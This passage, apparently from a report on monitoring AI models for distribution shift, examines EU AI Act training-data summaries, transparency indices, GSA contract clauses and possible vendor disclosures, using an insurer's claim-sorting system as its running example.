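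Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. These counts don't measure how many organisations use each technique, because one website may describe a tool with thousands of customers. The monitoring company Coralogix, for example, claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which suggests demand but is not evidence that the product detects harmful shifts.

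Existing evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as accuracy and speed. Few measure whether monitoring helped the people who received the alerts or improved the organisation's results. Detection and alerting are mostly automatic, but people still do much of the setup and investigation. A detector can therefore pass its technical test and still be of little use to an insurer that has nobody to read the messages that triggered an alarm.

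### Failures that never become cases

Published cases cannot show what share of harmful shifts monitoring catches, because a failure is reported only if someone notices it, can get the outcomes and decides to publish. Michigan Medicine had researchers who could do all of this. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the first Epic model, which covered 11 sites, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025. The studies can't show how well it worked at the others.

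The pandemic studies are also limited because researchers knew roughly when the shift began and could look for an alarm around that date. A gradual change in how doctors record symptoms has no clear start date, and if no monitor detects it, researchers may never know it happened.

The missing reports could also make monitoring or models look worse than they are, because hospitals have less reason to publish when a model works as advertised or when they catch a small problem and fix it the same week. To estimate how often monitoring fails, researchers would have to choose hospitals at random, audit the same model the same way at each one, and publish every result.

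## What vendors disclose and what monitoring would need

To test for shift from training, a deployer needs facts about P, and usually only the vendor has them. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act now makes some of these facts public by requiring any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty began on 2 August 2025, and vendors have until August 2027 to cover older models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that publishes nothing up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

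### Two summaries, field by field

Suppose the insurer is choosing between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It can read OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5. The two summaries follow the same form.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | Very little without shares |
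| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026, for some data | July 2026, for some data | Flag messages about later events |
| Languages | Strong in English, "substantial" in EU and other languages | Many, with less Basque, Breton and Korean | Choose which languages to check first |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl and others, unnamed | Common Crawl, and datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Search Common Crawl for the deployer's vocabulary |
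| Crawled websites | Kinds of site, no names | Kinds of site, no names | Very little |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, with users' permission | Ask whether the deployer's own messages are included |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | From unnamed language, speech and vision models | Almost none |

Vendors report the amount of training text by choosing one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. If a vendor chooses the top band, the insurer can work out that any kind of text making up a millionth of the data comes to at least 10 million tokens, about as much as its customers write in a year at 100 tokens a message. But it can't find out whether claim messages make up a millionth of the data or a billionth.

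The latest collection date is more useful. GPT-6 Astra's training data can't describe a battery recall that the maker first announced in September 2026, so the insurer can start its list of later events there. The date doesn't show where coverage becomes thin, though, which is why the insurer would still have to estimate an effective cutoff by asking the model questions. OpenAI also gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Data from June to August presumably came from other sources, so the model may know little about a recall in July. (The crawling period begins more than two years before OpenAI's founding in December 2015, so it apparently includes pages that somebody else collected.)

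Neither company gives a percentage for any language, so the insurer couldn't use these summaries to set the limit for the Portuguese monitor described earlier. Anthropic's list does suggest that handlers should check Korean messages before French ones. But a language with a low volume of data compared with English could still have billions of tokens.

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, so the insurer could search it for "ADAS recal" and other garage shorthand. The archive has many versions, collected at different times, and most vendors don't state which they used, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Vendors also filter the pages before training, so a term common in the archive may be rare in the training data.

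Synthetic data cause the opposite problem. OpenAI used models to generate extra examples in domains, languages and formats where specialised data are scarce, so garage shorthand could be more common in P than on the web. The insurer can't recreate these examples by running GPT-5.4, because it doesn't know OpenAI's prompts.

The field for crawled websites could have been the most useful. The European Commission asks vendors to list the top 10% of all domains they scraped, or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. With that list, the insurer could look for garage forums and parts suppliers, then download pages from the listed sites as a rough sample of the web part of P. OpenAI instead named kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic did much the same, adding that its sources include addresses ending in .com,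 .org and .net. As of August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no vendor that named the websites it crawled.

The vendors' answers about user data matter because the insurer replays the same 500 messages after every update. If its old messages and corrected answers went into training, the new version might have memorised them, and the replay would no longer be a fair test. OpenAI's answer refers to individuals using products such as ChatGPT, and Anthropic's refers to its contracts and users' choices, so the insurer should check its own contract.

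Both forms end with an optional field for other information about data processing, where a vendor could have given the share of data in each topic or language. OpenAI entered "N/A" and Anthropic entered "Not applicable".

### Which model a summary describes

OpenAI's description of the types and quantities of data covers GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if its content would be identical for each. If a vendor trains a model further on data that change the summary's content, the vendor must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant.

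These rules make the summary a poor way to detect model changes. A vendor that has trained on 15 trillion tokens could add another trillion, half of it from new kinds of sources, and tick the same size band and describe the data as broad and multilingual. The insurer can't conclude from an unchanged summary that its model is unchanged, and a revised summary may appear months after the replay test raised an alarm.

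Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The AI Accountability Lab found that separate summaries from Anthropic and Mistral often show important differences, while Google used one document for a whole family even where training differed significantly. With separate summaries, the insurer can at least compare two versions before it switches. If the collection date has changed, it can update its list of events after that date to start from the new one.

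### How typical these summaries are

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them. In early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that, by the lab's preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't seem to have one. Vendors have published many more summaries since August, when the lab had found 39, but the number that seem to be missing has also grown, from 20.

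In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) check a summary against 242 metrics, 46 of them about crawled data. They give it a transparency grade for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade for how easily people can find, understand and act on it.

GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 scored D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Seven scored A+, most of them from developers that train on open data, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, though two came from Bria AI, which makes image generators.

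These grades measure usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. A photographer who wants to know whether a dataset contains her pictures can use a complete list of datasets even if it gives no proportions. The insurer needs the proportions, which it can work out for open datasets by downloading the data and counting. A high grade therefore often coincides with good conditions for monitoring, but it doesn't measure those conditions.

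Even a relatively open company may have missing summaries. The Lab could not find summaries for several of IBM's recent Granite models, yet IBM scored 95 out of 100 for an earlier Granite model in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, covers 13 companies and 100 indicators, each worth a point if the company discloses the information.

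The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. Part of the fall is probably due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, including Midjourney and xAI with 14 points each, all scored below the average. But some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but later stopped.

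Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data and three cover how it processed them. The other five are the closest to what a monitor needs:

- the size of the data
- the mix of languages
- the mix of domains, such as law or medicine
- whether a third party has direct access to the data
- whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate the data.

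These 20 belong to a group of 34 that also covers computing power and other resources. The average company scored 9.2 of the 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. IBM must have scored all 34, because its total equals the sum of the highest scores in the index's three groups. So a commercial vendor can disclose its mix of languages and domains, at least for a model like IBM's Granite.

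The three highest scorers mainly sell to other businesses. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that such companies scored around five times as many points on training resources as the others. Business customers may be asking for this information, or these companies may have less to lose by disclosing it. One company, however, refused to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for vendors that focus on businesses.

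### Why the summaries leave out what a monitor needs

The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, according to a presentation by the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that wrote the template. The summary should therefore be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The European Commission also mentions data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science. Lawmakers did not design the summary for deployers who want to monitor distribution shift.

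The Commission also tried to protect trade secrets, so it asks for less detail about some kinds of source than others. Finding a good mix of data takes many expensive training runs, and a competitor that could read the mix in a public document would avoid that expense. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's law on training-data disclosure, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

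Naming sources can also expose vendors to expensive lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had read in August. A vendor's lawyers may consider that omission prudent, but the summary exists mainly to let rights holders find such sources.

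Privacy is another reason for vendors not to publish the training text. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, which a public copy would spread further. Open Future (2024), a European organisation that campaigns for open access to knowledge, accepts that privacy and copyright prevent vendors from sharing everything. It argues that these concerns make a description of the data more necessary, and that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding one.

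Although privacy is a strong argument against releasing training documents, a vendor can disclose that 2% of its training tokens came from medical text without revealing anyone's medical history. Trade secrecy is a better argument against releasing such totals, but a rough figure gives away much less than an exact one.

### What the law gives a deployer

A separate EU rule, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, requires vendors to give documentation to anyone who intends to integrate the model into their own AI system. An insurer in the EU that builds its own claim-sorting system on the model would probably qualify. The documentation must help the insurer understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII requires it to include at least the type and origin of the training data and how the vendor selected and cleaned the data.

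The vendor doesn't have to publish this documentation, so in principle it could contain more than the public summary. But Annex XII doesn't require shares, samples or statistics, and the article protects trade secrets too. Vendors of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. The insurer can request the documentation in a single email, along with answers to specific questions about trade text and languages.

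California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which developers may give as a general range), the period of collection and the use of synthetic data. It would be about as useful for monitoring as the EU summary.

US rules for health-record software have come closer to what monitoring needs. Since January 2025, companies such as Epic have had to give hospitals details of the predictive models they supply with certified software. These details include which patients were in the training data, how well the data represented different groups, and how relevant it was to the intended setting. A hospital could compare its own patients with that description before turning on a sepsis model. In December 2025 the US health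 department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital would need to check which still apply.

### Notice and testing in US government contracts

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has addressed the problem with a new contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because vendors can edit their own terms.

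Three of its terms would be valuable to any deployer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post that recommends them to private buyers, goes through the details:

- **Notice of harmful changes.** The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, or weakens its safeguards. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects it found.
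- **Time to test a successor.** Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Tests by the buyer.** The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff actually use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools.

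The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, and by then the buyer may have been using the worse version for some time. The contractor also can't report harm it hasn't noticed. A vendor that tests new versions on mathematics and programming wouldn't discover that one now confuses hail with water damage. An insurer with this clause would therefore still have to replay its stored messages every week.

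The side-by-side period would help the insurer more, because it could compare the two versions on current messages before switching. The insurer receives about 8,600 messages in 30 days and could send all of them to both versions. If the versions answer 6% of the messages differently, handlers have to label only about 515, which takes less than nine hours at a minute each. They can skip the rest because two identical answers are either both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the old version is right on 300 of the 515 and the new one on 150, switching would lower accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points.

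The right to run tests is less useful to the insurer, which can already send its hosted model any message, than to a buyer whose AI is built into a product such as a document editor. That buyer has no direct way to submit hundreds of test cases.

The clause is weaker when the contractor doesn't control the model. If another company retires the model, the contractor only has to report the retirement within five business days of learning about it and make its best efforts to arrange access to the successor when one becomes available. An insurer that buys through a software integrator would face the same limit.

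Private customers already get some notice. According to Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended a successor. The insurer can use a notice period like this to test the successor properly if it has its messages and agreed answers ready.

### Domain shares

The buyer learns nothing about P from these contract terms. A vendor could provide that information without handing over its training data, for example in a table showing how much text came from each domain.

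Suppose the vendor discloses that it trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which 0.001% were about vehicle repair. That is 150 million tokens, or about 15 years' worth of the insurer's messages. If another 2% were about household matters, the insurer would have far more reason to worry about messages from garages than from tenants. It could rank all its message types this way and have handlers check those with the least related training text first.

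The table would not produce a useful alarm by itself, because the insurer's mix of messages will always differ greatly from that of a general-purpose training set. The insurer also can't convert 150 million tokens into an expected accuracy. And a domain called "vehicle repair" might consist of owners' manuals, with no trade shorthand.

A detailed table would reveal much of the vendor's training data mix. Rounding each amount to the nearest power of ten would protect most of that information, because it would hide the differences competitors care about, such as whether computer code makes up 15% or 25% of the data. The insurer mainly wants to know whether a domain has a hundred million tokens or a hundred billion, and the rounded figures would still show that.

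Domain composition is the only one of the four kinds of disclosure considered here that vendors already provide in some form. IBM satisfied the index's indicator for it, and when a model's training data is open, anyone can count how much comes from each domain.

### Embedding statistics

A vendor could also run its training text through a public encoder and publish the mean and covariance of the embeddings. An encoder such as bge-small-en-v1.5 produces 384 numbers per text, so the vendor would publish 384 means and 73,920 distinct variances and covariances. The insurer could then compute the Fréchet distance between its own messages and the training data.

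With a general-purpose model, a single mean and covariance for all the training data would mislead. Suppose the encoder gives each text a single number. The training texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the insurer's messages have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The distance is 0.5² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.06. Most of this comes from the insurer's messages being less varied than the whole web, which is not a problem. If stray job applications then raise the standard deviation to 0.3 without changing the mean, the distance falls to 0.5² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.74, and the monitor would report that the messages had become more like the training data.

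Separate statistics for many clusters would work better. The vendor could divide its training text into 1,000 clusters of similar texts and publish the size, mean μ and covariance Σ of each. For a message with embedding x, the insurer would calculate the squared distance to cluster k,

d² = (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

and find the nearest cluster. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations between the message and the cluster's mean. A message far from every cluster, or near only a very small one, would be a candidate for checking. The whole file would have about 74 million numbers and take up roughly 300 megabytes.

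This is the most informative of the public options because it needs no list of domains agreed in advance. It would still miss the scooter fires if the encoder places them among ordinary fires. It would also show where the training text lies but not how well the model learned it.

The published mean of a large cluster reveals almost nothing about any single document. In a cluster of a million texts, one document moves the mean by about a millionth of its distance from the others. Small clusters are riskier because someone who already has nine of a cluster's ten documents can multiply the mean by ten, subtract the nine known embeddings and obtain the tenth. An embedding can reveal much of a text's content, so the vendor would have to merge small clusters or add random noise. Competitors would also learn the mix of topics in the training data from the clusters' sizes.

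The EU template has no field for such statistics, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic volunteered them. The closest existing practice is at Google Cloud, which has a tool that saves summary statistics during training, but the tool is for customers who train their own models.

### A held-out sample

Several methods described earlier, including D3M, failed for the insurer because it had no examples from P. The vendor could hold some texts back from training and release them, or release only the model's scores on them.

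With 500 such scores, the insurer could test individual messages for shift from the training data. It would score each new message for strangeness by the same method and flag the message if at most 24 of the 500 held-out scores were at least as high. If the message came from the same distribution as the held-out texts, the chance of a flag would be at most 25/501, or just under 5%.

The sample has to come from the part of P that resembles insurance claims. If only one training text in 100,000 does, a random sample of 5,000 texts has about a 5% chance of containing even one. The vendor would need to sample within domains, for example 500 texts about household insurance and 500 about vehicle repair. The insurer would also need the vendor to return a comparable score for each new message, which a service that returns only text doesn't do.

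Releasing the texts would raise the copyright and privacy problems again. If the vendor left out every text it had no right to share, the sample would no longer represent the training data. Releasing 500 scores per domain avoids both problems and reveals very little. The vendor must compute new scores for each version of the model, since the old ones won't apply. If it publishes the texts, it also needs new texts each time, because later web crawls will pick up the old ones.

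A deployer that uses a fully open model may not have to ask for data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out GSA's definition of such a model, which requires public training, validation and testing datasets. The validation and testing datasets should contain texts held back from training. The vendors of the leading hosted models don't appear to offer anything equivalent.

### A comparison run by the vendor

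The vendor could instead keep its data private and run the test for its customers. The insurer would send 200 garage messages, and the vendor would report how much similar text its training data contained, perhaps in broad bands such as "less than a million tokens" or "more than a billion". This would answer the insurer's question more directly than any public table and would work even for shorthand that no list of domains mentions.

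The insurer reveals little new in the exchange, because the vendor already processes all of its messages. The insurer's contract would only need to forbid the vendor from keeping the 200 messages or training on them.

The vendor takes a bigger risk, because a publisher could pose as a customer, submit chapters of its own novels and learn from the answers whether the vendor had trained on them. To prevent this, the vendor could reject requests that cover fewer than, say, 100 messages from different writers, report only broad bands and limit the number of requests. Even with these limits, vendors that fear lawsuits may decide that the service isn't worth offering, and no major vendor appears to offer it.

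The insurer would also have to trust the result, since a vendor that wants to keep a customer has a reason to define "similar" loosely. An outside auditor with access to the training data could run the comparison instead. IBM satisfied the index's indicator on direct third-party access, so at least one commercial vendor has accepted outside access, the first condition for such an audit.
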